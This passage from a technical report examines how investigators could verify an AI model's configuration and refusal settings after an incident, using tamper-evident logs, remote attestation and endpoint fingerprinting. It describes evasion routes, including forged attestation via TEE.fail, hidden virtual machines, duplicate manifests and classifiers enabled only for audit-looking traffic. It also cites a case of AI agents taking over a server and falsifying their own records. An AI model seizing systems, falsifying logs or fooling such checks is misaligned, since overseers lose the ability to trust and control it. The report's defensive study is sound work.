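Secrecy also makes it easier to cheat. A developer could register two manifests for the same run, one with the classifier on and one with it off, and later disclose whichever suits it. Nobody could tell from the salted hashes that the manifests contradict each other. But if the run's ID is visible next to each hash, anyone can see that the run has two manifests. SCITT already has a visible field for a statement's subject, which could hold the ID. Agent Flight Recorder has a good rule for duplicates: the earlier root counts, and a conflicting later one from the same account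 is evidence of misbehaviour. When a developer registers manifests in hourly batches, duplicates can be hidden inside a batch, so the investigator would have to ask for the run IDs of all the manifests in it.

A manifest would have helped investigators in the July case. OpenAI could have given them a checkpoint hash from before the attack to compare with the files it later moved to restricted storage. They could also have checked the phrase "reduced cyber refusals" against a list of filters written before the incident. The manifest would not have settled how much refusal training the research model had, unless it also contained a hash of the training record.

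### Recent designs for AI agents

In 2026, researchers proposed several tamper-evident logs for agents. *Right to History* (2026) applies the certificate logs' design to agents' actions on a computer's operating system. The idea is also entering standards. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes a September IETF draft on agent identity and authorisation that requires agents' audit records to be tamper-evident. The draft is still a work in progress and is not yet binding.

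Agent Flight Recorder records more about settings than a general activity log does. For each action, it stores the guardrails that checked it, their verdicts and the version of the policy in force. It also stores any human approval, hashes of the agent's software and tools, and whether the action ran in a test or production environment. It has no field for a hash of the model's weights, perhaps because it runs alongside the agent's tools and not at the inference host, which would have to supply that hash.

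The prototype added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Writing a root to the blockchain after every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, so five days of calls from 1,200 agents, about 52 million events, would cost roughly $1,200. Writing a root once an hour instead would cost less than a dollar over the same period. In tests, the full system detected all edits, deletions, reorderings and forks (split histories) and raised no false alarms. A correctly built hash chain with an outside anchor should detect all of these by design, so the result is better evidence that the code works than that the system would withstand a determined attacker.

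Logs like these could also make short retention periods less damaging. aiAuthZ erases the encrypted text of old entries but keeps the hashes, so the chain remains valid. An inference host could do the same with old prompts and still check any copies found later against the hashes.

### False and missing entries

A tamper-evident log can preserve a false statement intact. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. If Anthropic had registered a manifest for its cybersecurity tests in April, the manifest would presumably have listed the machines as having no internet access. That would have been wrong even though every proof was valid. A hash chain over the July transcripts would likewise have preserved the agents' false entries unchanged.

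Missing entries are harder to deal with because there is nothing to check. Zhao gives an invented example of a company whose agent needs a person's approval to send emails. The agent's signed, hash-chained log contains three external emails. The company's mail gateway, which the agent doesn't control, shows four from the same account. The log passes every cryptographic check because nobody changed the three entries.

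Zhao also proves that better cryptography cannot reveal actions an agent leaves out of its own log. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails one month. Its log would be identical if it had also sent a third without approval and not recorded it, so nobody who reads only the log can tell whether the agent followed the rule. Signatures and outside copies of the root don't help, since they would be identical too. Zhao cites a similar result from an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of a harness that kept its own log. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

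A developer's claims about its settings are easier to refute than to confirm. One authentic manifest with "classifier: off" disproves a developer's claim that it never runs a certain model without classifiers. Confirming the claim requires a list of all the model's runs from someone the developer doesn't control. If the developer rents its processors, the compute host could come close to providing this list by recording when the processors were busy. An investigator could then look for hours of heavy use with no registered manifest. The comparison would be rough, because training also keeps processors busy, and it might easily miss a small run. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside host to keep these records.

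Agreements can also discourage omissions. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust. Similarly, an insurer might refuse to cover an incident from a run that the developer had not registered beforehand. This wouldn't reveal hidden runs, but it would give the developer a reason not to hide them.

Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, quotes Kelsey's warning that logs like his work only if the logging machine is uncompromised when it writes an entry. After a takeover, the intruder decides what the machine writes. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit, and note that more frequent anchoring shortens the period an intruder can rewrite. In July, agents took control of the server hosting their message board a week before OpenAI copied the board. If the server had sent a root of its files to an outside witness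 every hour, investigators could have confirmed nearly everything from before the takeover, but they would still have had to treat anything from the following week as suspect.

A compromised machine could also log the hash of the approved checkpoint while running a different one. The log would contain no sign of the substitution, so detecting it requires hardware evidence of what the machine loaded.

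## What remote attestation can prove about a running model

In remote attestation, a machine's hardware records a hash, called a measurement, of the software the machine loads. It then signs the measurement with a key that the machine's owner should not be able to access. If this works, an investigator doesn't have to take the developer's word for what was running, but still has to trust the chip and its maker.

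### From a random number to a verdict

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334, 2023) gives the usual names for the parties to remote attestation. The attester is the machine under examination. A verifier checks the attester's evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. The endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the chip's ability to measure and sign. A reference value provider supplies the hashes that the approved software should produce. After an incident, the attester would be the developer's server, the relying party might be an insurer or the affected platform, and the verifier could be a security company that both sides accept.

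A typical exchange has six steps:

1. The verifier picks a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The server's hardware puts the nonce and its stored measurements into a report and signs the report with its attestation key.
3. The verifier checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the chip maker's root key, which it already holds.
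4. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the firmware has no known flaws and that debugging is off.
5. It compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. It signs a verdict and sends it to the relying party.

The measurements in step 2 date from when the machine started. Each stage of the start-up hashes the next one before handing over control, and the hardware combines the hashes in a register that software can extend but can't overwrite:

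- r₁ = hash(0, bootloader)
- r₂ = hash(r₁, operating system)
- r₃ = hash(r₂, model server)

This is a hash chain whose latest value is stored inside the chip. If somebody starts a modified operating system, r₂ changes, and no program that runs afterwards can bring r₃ back to the expected value. Only a restart clears the register.

A match in step 5 shows only that the server loaded the software the reference value provider described, and that provider will often be the developer. If the developer keeps the source code secret, the verifier learns that the developer runs the program it claims to run, but not what the program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) therefore recommends making the source code available to every party. It also describes reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file. An investigator could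 then compile the program, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the attestation report.

It also matters who fills each role. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a product that uses an Intel service as its verifier. Intel is independent of Cohere, which is probably what most customers care about. But if the server has an Intel processor, Intel both vouches for the chip and checks its evidence, so other companies may not catch Intel's mistakes.

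### What the hardware measures

Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor typically encrypts. In theory, even an administrator with full control of the rest of the machine can't read or change what is inside. Early TEEs had room only for small, specially written programs. Newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer), so a developer can run an ordinary model server inside one.

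| Technology | What it protects | What it measures | What other software must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Its initial contents, plus registers that the boot software extends | Weights, prompts and filter settings |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Its initial memory at launch | The same, and any boot stage that the initial memory doesn't cover |
| NVIDIA confidential GPU | Data and computation on the GPU | The GPU's firmware, tied to the identity of the chip | Everything about the model |
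| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine inside a rented one | The software image it starts from | Weights, and any other file loaded later |

Large models run on GPUs, so a report from the main processor covers only part of the machine. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how software in the virtual machine requests a report from the GPU at startup and passes it on with the processor's report. The processor and GPU encrypt the data that travels between them. One practical obstacle the paper lists is that the largest models need many GPUs and don't fit into a single trusted execution environment (TEE).

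None of these measurements covers the weights by default. The measured program is typically a general model server, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic note may work with a wide range of models. A verifier who relied only on the hardware's own measurements would know which server software was running but not which model.

The measurements describe the machine at start-up. A nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce, which Birkholz and colleagues call "rough" timing, but the measurements inside may be weeks old. If an intruder has since taken over the operating system and replaced a program, the report could look the same as before. Tinfoil, a company that sells attested inference, reduces a related risk by including a configuration file in the measurement. According to Gloria Z, a small program runs first, enforces the file's requirements, checks the GPUs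 and adds the results to the signed report.

### Tying an output to a configuration

The measured software has to record the rest of the configuration itself. It would need to hash the weights, prompts and safety classifiers, as a manifest does, and also:

- the threshold above which each classifier blocks
- the routing code, which decides whether a request goes to a classifier, to a fallback model or, for an exempt account, past both
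- every command-line option, environment variable and feature flag that can change any of these

Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing rule can leave out important properties of a model. For example, if the rule doesn't fix the order of the weights, or if the server hashes them too early in loading, two models that behave differently could have the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

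Options and flags have caused real problems. WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features such as message summaries in TEEs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, can't read the messages. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The first lesson in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) is "Never trust data outside your measurement". Gloria Z thinks gaps in the measurement are perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail.

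These hashes describe a server. To connect them with a particular output, the measured software can generate a signing key inside the TEE and never let the private half out. The chip then vouches for the key, and the key signs a record of each answer:

- report = chip's signature on (nonce, measurements, hash of the public key)
- record = key's signature on (hashes of the weights, system prompt, input and output, classifier version and verdict)

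An investigator who finds an answer in a transcript can hash it, find the matching record, and check the key's signature and then the chip's report on the key. If every check passes, and the measured software works as its source code suggests, the attested server produced that text with those settings.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces a new attestation for every answer. The attestation binds the answer to the prompt, the model's hash and the model's score in an earlier audit. For the audit, the developer loads the model into a trusted execution environment (TEE) and the auditor loads the test, without either seeing the other's material. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model and the test.

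The audit score could help establish whether a checkpoint had refusal training, which is the hardest question about refusals. A hash identifies the checkpoint but doesn't show how it was trained. If the model declined 97% of requests in a test made up of harmful ones, every later record with the same weights hash would come with good evidence that the model normally refuses. In the July case, outsiders could have learned from a score like this how readily OpenAI's research model refused harmful requests, without getting the weights. A different system prompt could change the result, so the audit would have to use the prompt from the run or a similar one.

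### A classifier outside the measurement

Suppose a developer runs a model in a TEE on server A and its cyber classifier on server B, an ordinary machine. The measured software on A sends each answer to B and releases it only if B replies "allow". An agent using the model then breaks into a hospital's network, and the hospital's insurer asks whether the classifier was on. The developer hands over the chip's report on A and the signed records.

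| Question | Evidence | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Did A load the approved server software? | Measurements that match the reference values | Yes |
| Which checkpoint wrote the answer? | The weights hash in the signed record | Yes |
| Did A wait for a reply from B? | Source code that requires one | Yes, unless the code has a bug |
| Did B run the classifier? | The word "allow" | No |

An engineer might have replaced the classifier on B with a one-line program that always replies "allow", perhaps for a test, and forgotten to change it back. A's measurements would be the same, and all the signatures would still be valid. Encrypting the connection to B wouldn't reveal the swap, because B's certificate shows only that the machine at the other end holds B's key.

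The simplest solution is to run the classifier inside A's TEE and measure it with everything else. If the classifier needs its own machine, B needs a TEE too. A must check B's report before accepting a verdict, and B should sign each verdict with a key that never leaves its TEE. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) mentions a similar safeguard as a future possibility, in which the model would run only with a signature from a safety classifier. The signature would be good evidence only if nobody could use the key without running the classifier. The measurement must also include the classifier's threshold, because somebody could otherwise set it so high that the approved classifier would still check every answer but never block one.

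Meta opened some of these settings to outside checks. NCC Group (2025), a second security company that reviewed the WhatsApp system, examined public proofs for the prompts and the software images. It also reviewed the prompt of a separate model that checks the summaries.

Resellers can create a similar gap. Phala's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page in a catalogue of private AI services, lists an Intel TDX attestation and a signature for the model's responses. A buyer would need to know whether the attestation covers the machine that runs Claude or a relay that forwards requests to it. A relay seems more likely because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret. An attested relay could prove which request it forwarded and which answer it received, but Anthropic would still have to prove which configuration produced the answer.

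### Why the evidence has to exist before the incident

A chip can attest only to its present state. OpenAI had stopped all use of its research model by 25 July, so an investigator requesting an attestation in August would have had no running server to examine. Even if a server is still running, any restart since the incident would have cleared its registers.

Somebody has to collect attestation reports during the run. The developer could choose the nonces and store the reports itself, but outsiders would then have no independent evidence of when the chip signed them. Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock, so the chip may not be able to add a reliable time either. An outside witness could solve this by sending a new nonce every hour and keeping the replies. Alternatively, the developer could use the latest root of a public log as the nonce and then register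 the report in the same log. This would show that the chip signed the report after the root was published and before the report was registered.

Without a freshness check, a server could present a genuine report from last month to hide a change it made yesterday. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists missing freshness guarantees in the attestation among its high-severity findings. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* says both that Meta addressed every issue before the feature's release and that it resolved "most of them" before launch.

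Besides the attestation reports, an investigator would need the certificates, the GPUs' reports, the signed records of the outputs, and the software image from which each measurement was computed. If the developer deleted the image, the investigator would have an authentic hash but would not know what program it came from.

Stored evidence can also lose value when researchers discover new flaws. Gloria Z advises treating machines with old firmware as insecure as soon as a vulnerability is known and a patch exists. If somebody publishes an attack in June, a report from March still has some value, but an investigator would have to consider who might have known about the flaw in March. If the attack lets people forge reports, the March report would be much stronger evidence with a record from that time in an outside log.

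### The second, unattested machine

In the simplest case, a developer proves that one server ran an approved model with its classifiers on, while the agents ran on another server. Gloria Z points out that this can also happen on a single physical machine, because the hypervisor, the software that manages a machine's virtual machines, could start a second virtual machine with a different model or no monitoring. TEEs isolate virtual machines from each other, so the attested virtual machine cannot detect the second.

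She also estimates how much computation a small gap could hide. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hidden 1% of the GPUs would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That number of operations is a threshold for restricted training in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose fellowship supported her work. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and those 100 GPUs would probably be enough to run several copies of a large model.

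One possible remedy is to encrypt the weights and have a key server give the decryption key only to attested machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this arrangement and recommend logging each use of the key. The log would give an investigator a list of every machine that had received the key, including any the developer had forgotten. OpenAI's extra checkpoint of 29 July might have turned up sooner in such a list.

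The key server protects well against thieves but less well against the developer, who may have another copy of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that a model normally exists unencrypted before it enters the system, because it was trained outside a TEE. They suggest destroying the unencrypted copies afterwards or, for the most dangerous models, training inside a TEE so that even the developer has no direct access. Anthropic is also exploring a system in which other parties run independent key servers. If an outside body held the only key and nobody had an unencrypted copy of the weights, its log would be a nearly complete list of the places where the model could run. Developers have good reason to resist this, because an outage at the outside body could shut down their service.

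Other checks look for hidden computing. A verifier could compare a data centre's declared work with its power use and network traffic. It could also have a GPU run a quick calculation on the weights that the developer claims are in its memory. If the GPU had a different model loaded, it couldn't fetch the right weights in time. Such tests make it harder to hide a large operation, but Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems with no settled solution.

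Signed records can help narrow down which model took the actions in an incident. If every answer from OpenAI's attested servers in July had come with a signed record, investigators could have tried to match the actions that Hugging Face recovered with commands in those answers. Many unmatched actions would have suggested that another model was involved, but a few would have been harder to interpret, because scripts carried out some of the actions and agents falsified some of the tool calls in their transcripts.

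### Systems in use

Companies mostly use attestation for AI to protect their users' privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (which handles AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's servers), Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's system work similarly. According to Gloria Z, the user's device checks the server's attestation and then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Google Cloud offers other companies a toolkit for building such connections to their own model servers.

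Apple keeps a public log of its software images so that outsiders can inspect what its servers run. Such a log makes it harder to send one person's requests to a specially modified server without leaving a trace. An investigator could use the log to identify which images existed on a given date, but would need a stored attestation to tell which one was running when a particular request was processed.

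The privacy of these systems can also hinder an investigation. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists as an advantage that the provider can't read users' queries and nobody can obtain them with a subpoena. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, each session starts with empty memory and has no permanent storage. An investigator might then have strong evidence of which software ran but no record of what it did. Gloria Z proposes that the measured software send every input through safety classifiers and regularly add a summary of its work to a tamper-evident log.

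Anthropic's design instead aims to keep the trusted part as small as possible. A loader in an isolated virtual machine decrypts the weights and the user's data and passes them to the AI chip. The loader accepts only programs with a signature from Anthropic's build system, which shows that several engineers reviewed them. Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often without endangering the weights.

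This design is a sensible way to keep weights secret, but it provides little evidence about refusals. The loader works with many models, so its measurement doesn't show which one is running. The system prompt, classifiers and routing may all be outside the attested part. For the design to be useful after an incident, Anthropic would have to add a weights hash and something like the classifier's signature. In 2025 Anthropic described the work as early research and said it was too soon to predict which features it would offer. Its partner, Pattern Labs, has since become Irregular, the company that ran the test environments in Anthropic's 2026 incidents. Attesting Claude's servers would not have revealed that those test machines were online, because the network setting was in another company's system.

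### What attestation costs

Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost of their system by running a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
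| Eight cores for the same hourly price, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Ordinary GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10% compared with the same number of cores outside it. The cost roughly doubled because an enclave needs a larger machine, part of which stays outside to run the host system. The biggest difference in cost came from using CPUs instead of GPUs. The paper's summary puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure matches the set-up without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). Based on the prices in the table, the prototype with the enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference.

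At 1.84 tokens a second, a million tokens would take more than six days, and many of the July transcripts are several million tokens long. That is too slow to run agents like OpenAI's. Confidential GPUs should remove most of the slowdown. Schnabl and colleagues think the overhead could fall to about five times, but did not measure it.

Fitting the model into the enclave also required storing its weights at lower precision. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the GPU version. It produced toxic text in 2.4% of the relevant tests, against 2.6% for the GPU version, so compression made little difference on that measure. The system can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, but an auditor who tested only the compressed version could not be sure exactly how often the original refuses.

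### When the owner is under investigation

In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that undermines the signatures behind attestation. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs physical access to the machine to place a device between the processor and its memory. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). The researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status. They broke Intel's TDX and the latest version of AMD's SEV-SNP. They also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection, which allowed an AI workload to run outside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and still pass attestation.

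Two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD* (2025) cites all three as a reason to doubt how much security the chip makers' products provide. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail. That is easier to understand because these products were originally meant mainly to protect against malicious software and administrators, while locked cages and cameras kept strangers away from the machines.

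Physical security doesn't protect attestation keys from a developer with its own data centre, which has physical access, time and skilled engineers. With one extracted key, the developer could sign a report stating that any software it chose had been running, including a server with every classifier on. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract its keys, but TEE.fail shows that an owner sometimes can. The chip maker is another point of failure, since anyone who can certify new attestation keys could produce valid reports without a chip.

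Attestation is therefore better evidence when the developer rents its machines. Anthropic's design relies on the compute providers for physical security, so in an investigation of Anthropic, its staff would need a provider's help to tamper with a processor. If the developer owns its machines, an outside body could register individual chips in advance, seal them and inspect the seals. A verifier could also accept only the registered chips instead of every chip from the same manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware. A forger would then have to break every maker's TEE, but breaking any one of them would be enough to leak the model.

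Even on a developer's own machines, attestation would catch many of the failures that have happened, which seem to have been honest mistakes. An engineer who loads the wrong checkpoint by accident won't also have attached a device to the memory to defeat attestation. The agents that took over parts of OpenAI's network in July couldn't have attached one, since they had only remote access. They might still have looked for a flaw in the software, and Gloria Z describes several past attacks on TEEs that needed no physical contact.

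If an outside log registers a developer's reports every hour, the developer also can't wait for an incident and then forge a better history. To deceive investigators, it would have to forge reports routinely, before anything had gone wrong, and keep the engineers who knew about it quiet.

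## Testing which model and refusal settings an endpoint serves

An investigator can test a model by asking it questions through its endpoint, the web address where a company serves the model. This requires only an account, whereas attestation requires special hardware and the developer's cooperation. Most research on such tests concerns resellers that charge for an expensive model and secretly serve a cheaper one. An investigator can use the same tests to check which model an endpoint runs, and similar ones to check how often it refuses requests.

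### Comparing two sets of answers

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester needs many answers from the endpoint and many from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the comparison as a standard statistical problem. Let P be the trusted copy's distribution of answers y to a prompt x, and Q the endpoint's. The hypotheses are

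- H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt in the test
- H₁: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one prompt

To choose between them, the tester estimates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two of the trusted copy's answers to the same prompt, q and q′ are two of the endpoint's, and E means the average. The kernel k measures how similar two answers are. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero.

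The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is a token, "the red fox ran" and "the red dog ran" score three. This method is crude, since one extra word at the start of an answer would shift everything after it, but it needed fewer samples than the more elaborate kernels. To check whether an MMD is too large to be due to chance, software can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the tester rejects H₀.

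Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each with a snippet of Wikipedia for the model to continue, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of a model. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested on Wikipedia. Training a model to stop refusing might therefore leave detectable traces in its answers to harmless prompts.

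In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints produced a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints' answers differed as much as a different model's would, but this doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model, because a faulty sampling setting can also change the answers. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose this in their paper and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

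### Why the test lost power

A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the MMD test did no better than chance when a compressed version produced one answer in five. The classifiers they trained to recognise a model's writing style were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing, at telling compressed versions from the originals. In earlier work, the same method had told different models apart about 98% of the time.

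Asking models to identify themselves also worked poorly. They usually named their family and developer correctly, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or compression got a reliable answer. A system prompt telling a model it was Llama often made it identify itself as Llama.

Tests can also raise false alarms about honest providers, who choose their own sampling settings and default prompts, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) adjusted the MMD test to prevent this, but with 200 requests the adjusted test had no power to detect a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time. The paper's own method did much better, but it requires the claimed model's weights.

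### Fingerprints from simple questions

Newer tests use much simpler questions. A model asked for a random number tends to favour certain numbers, and these differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five such questions 50 times each. For each question, they use a chi-squared test to compare the endpoint's answers with stored answers from the claimed model, and then combine the five results.

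The audit was tested on 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models studied most closely, its result was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-off cost of at most 96 cents to build the stored record.

The same answers can reveal whether an endpoint mixes the claimed model with a substitute. Suppose the claimed model picks "7" 80% of the time and the substitute picks it 30% of the time. An endpoint that picks "7" 65% of the time would fit a mixture in which the substitute answers 30% of requests, since 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. Miao and colleagues search for the substitute and the share that best explain all the answers together. In simulations with an equal mixture, the estimated share was typically off by about six percentage points after 250 requests. The simulations used stored answers from known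 models, so a real endpoint could be harder to assess.

The test can also fail when the model itself hasn't changed. GPT-6 Sol failed every time the researchers gave it a persona, a long context or a preference for certain options. A customer who suspects fraud would consider these failures false alarms, but they might be useful to an incident investigator because the system prompt is part of the configuration. However, the test can't distinguish a changed prompt from changed weights.

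One-word answers alone can often distinguish a genuine model from an impostor. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) collected such answers from 165 models in four languages for $34.44. With about 120 questions per check and a threshold that made the two error rates equal, the test wrongly rejected 10.6% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 10.6% of impostors. Using the full set of questions reduced both rates to 7.3%. The test is accurate enough for choosing which endpoints to investigate further, but its results are a poor basis for accusing a company.

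Active fingerprinting instead uses questions chosen to bring out the differences between models. *LLMmap* (2024) introduced the approach, using a trained classifier to identify the model from its answers. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) reports 93.89% accuracy with only three questions, but it also reports that paraphrasing the answers makes identification much less successful.

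Such classifiers work best on models they have seen before. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace modified checkpoints to the models they came from, LLMmap's first choice was right in only five of 22 cases. An internal test model is likely to be a modified checkpoint, so high accuracy on public models is weak evidence that a classifier will identify it correctly.

Nearly all these tests also need a trusted reference. For an open model, anyone can get one by running the published weights. For a closed model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the reference is normally OpenAI's own service. A customer can use it to expose a dishonest reseller, but if OpenAI itself is under investigation, investigators may have nothing independent to compare its answers with.

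*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined the MMD test with LLMmap to audit unofficial resellers, and warns that a pass doesn't certify that the provider serves the right model. The MMD test covers only the sampled answers.

### Counting refusals

An endpoint could pass all these tests with its safety classifiers switched off, because classifiers should rarely interfere with a random number or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Bruckner leaves refusals out of the fingerprint so that changes to safety systems don't affect it. To test refusals, a tester has to send requests that the production service normally declines.

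Suppose the production configuration refuses 95% of a set of such probes, and evaluation mode refuses 20%. An investigator sends ten probes and the endpoint refuses three. If each probe is independent of the others, the chance of exactly three refusals is

- in production: 120 × 0.95³ × 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.00000008
- in evaluation mode: 120 × 0.2³ × 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.2

where 120 is the number of ways to choose three probes from ten. The result is about 2.5 million times as likely in evaluation mode. This likelihood ratio multiplies whatever odds the investigator started with. Someone who had thought the odds were 1,000 to 1 against evaluation mode should now think they are about 2,500 to 1 in favour.

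Investigators should not believe a figure that high, because nobody can be that sure of the assumptions behind it. The table shows how the figure for the same three refusals changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio for evaluation mode |
|---|---|
| Ten independent probes and only two possible configurations | 2.5 million to 1 |
| A 1% chance that the account has an exemption and production refuses only 30% of its probes | 75 to 1 |
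| The seven answered probes are versions of one request, and the three refused are versions of another | 3.4 to 1 |

Each answered probe multiplies the ratio by 16, because evaluation mode answers 80% of probes and production mode answers 5%. Each refusal multiplies it by about 0.21. But if seven probes are rewordings of one request, the endpoint will probably answer all of them or none, so they provide little more evidence than one. In the extreme case, the ten probes give only two independent results, one answer and one refusal, and the ratio is 16 × 0.21, or about 3.4. The best remedy is to use requests on different subjects, which takes no more effort than rewording the same one.

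If an account has a custom configuration, an investigator may compare the wrong two possible settings. OpenAI's approved defenders, for example, get fewer classifier refusals than ordinary customers. If the account under test has such an exemption and normally gets refusals 30% of the time, three refusals in ten probes is the expected result. The investigator should therefore ask for a list of the account's exemptions before sending any probes.

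A provider can also recognise the auditor. Cai and colleagues describe providers that spot well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model, while other customers get the substitute. A provider could do the same with refusals by turning the classifiers on only for requests that look like an audit. If it did this and refused all ten probes, the simple calculation would wrongly give a ratio of 5.8 million to 1 in favour of production. If the investigator allows even a 1% chance of such special treatment, the ratio falls to about 100 to 1.

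Bruckner thinks everyday questions are hard for a provider to single out. Refusal probes are much easier to spot because requests for dangerous help stand out from ordinary traffic. Sending them from several ordinary-looking accounts over a few weeks would make them harder to spot, though a provider might still detect the pattern.

The investigator also needs a source for the 95% and 20% refusal rates. Anyone with an ordinary account can measure the production rate, but probably only the developer can measure the rate in evaluation mode. If the developer won't share that rate, the investigator can still show that an endpoint refuses far less often than the public service does, but not that its behaviour matches a particular test configuration.

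A low refusal rate also doesn't reveal which safeguard is missing, but the ten probes can still help determine whether the model is helpful-only. If a helpful-only version refused 1% of the probes, three refusals in ten would be about 1,800 times as likely under the configuration that refuses 20% as under the helpful-only one.

Testers also need to read replies carefully, because some services pass a blocked request to a weaker model. A tester who counted that model's reply as an answer from the requested model would underestimate how often the safeguards worked. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) describes separate tests for whether a particular classifier screens inputs or outputs. These tests focus on openly available classifiers, so they may not help much with a developer's private ones.

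### Evidence about the past

All these tests show how the endpoint behaves on the day of the test, not on the day of the incident. If a developer turns its classifiers back on an hour after an attack, a tester the next morning will find ordinary refusals. In July, outsiders couldn't have tested OpenAI's research model, because it had no public endpoint. They could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol through a customer account, but not in the configuration OpenAI used for ExploitGym.

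A tester can learn more about an endpoint's past if somebody was already monitoring it. Some services return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token, and compare the average log probabilities over time. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

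In a test on 290 altered versions of five small models, log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and the MMD test scored 0.670, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking and $146 with the MMD test. The main obstacle is access, since only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities.

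The team checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details. A tracker like this can date a change to within about a day, but someone still has to persuade or compel the provider to explain it.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text an endpoint returns. The tester looks for prompts on which two tokens almost tie as the most likely output. With randomness at its lowest setting, the endpoint sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the endpoint returns the same token every time. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them, at about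 a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods. But the tester must find the prompts and record the answers before the change.

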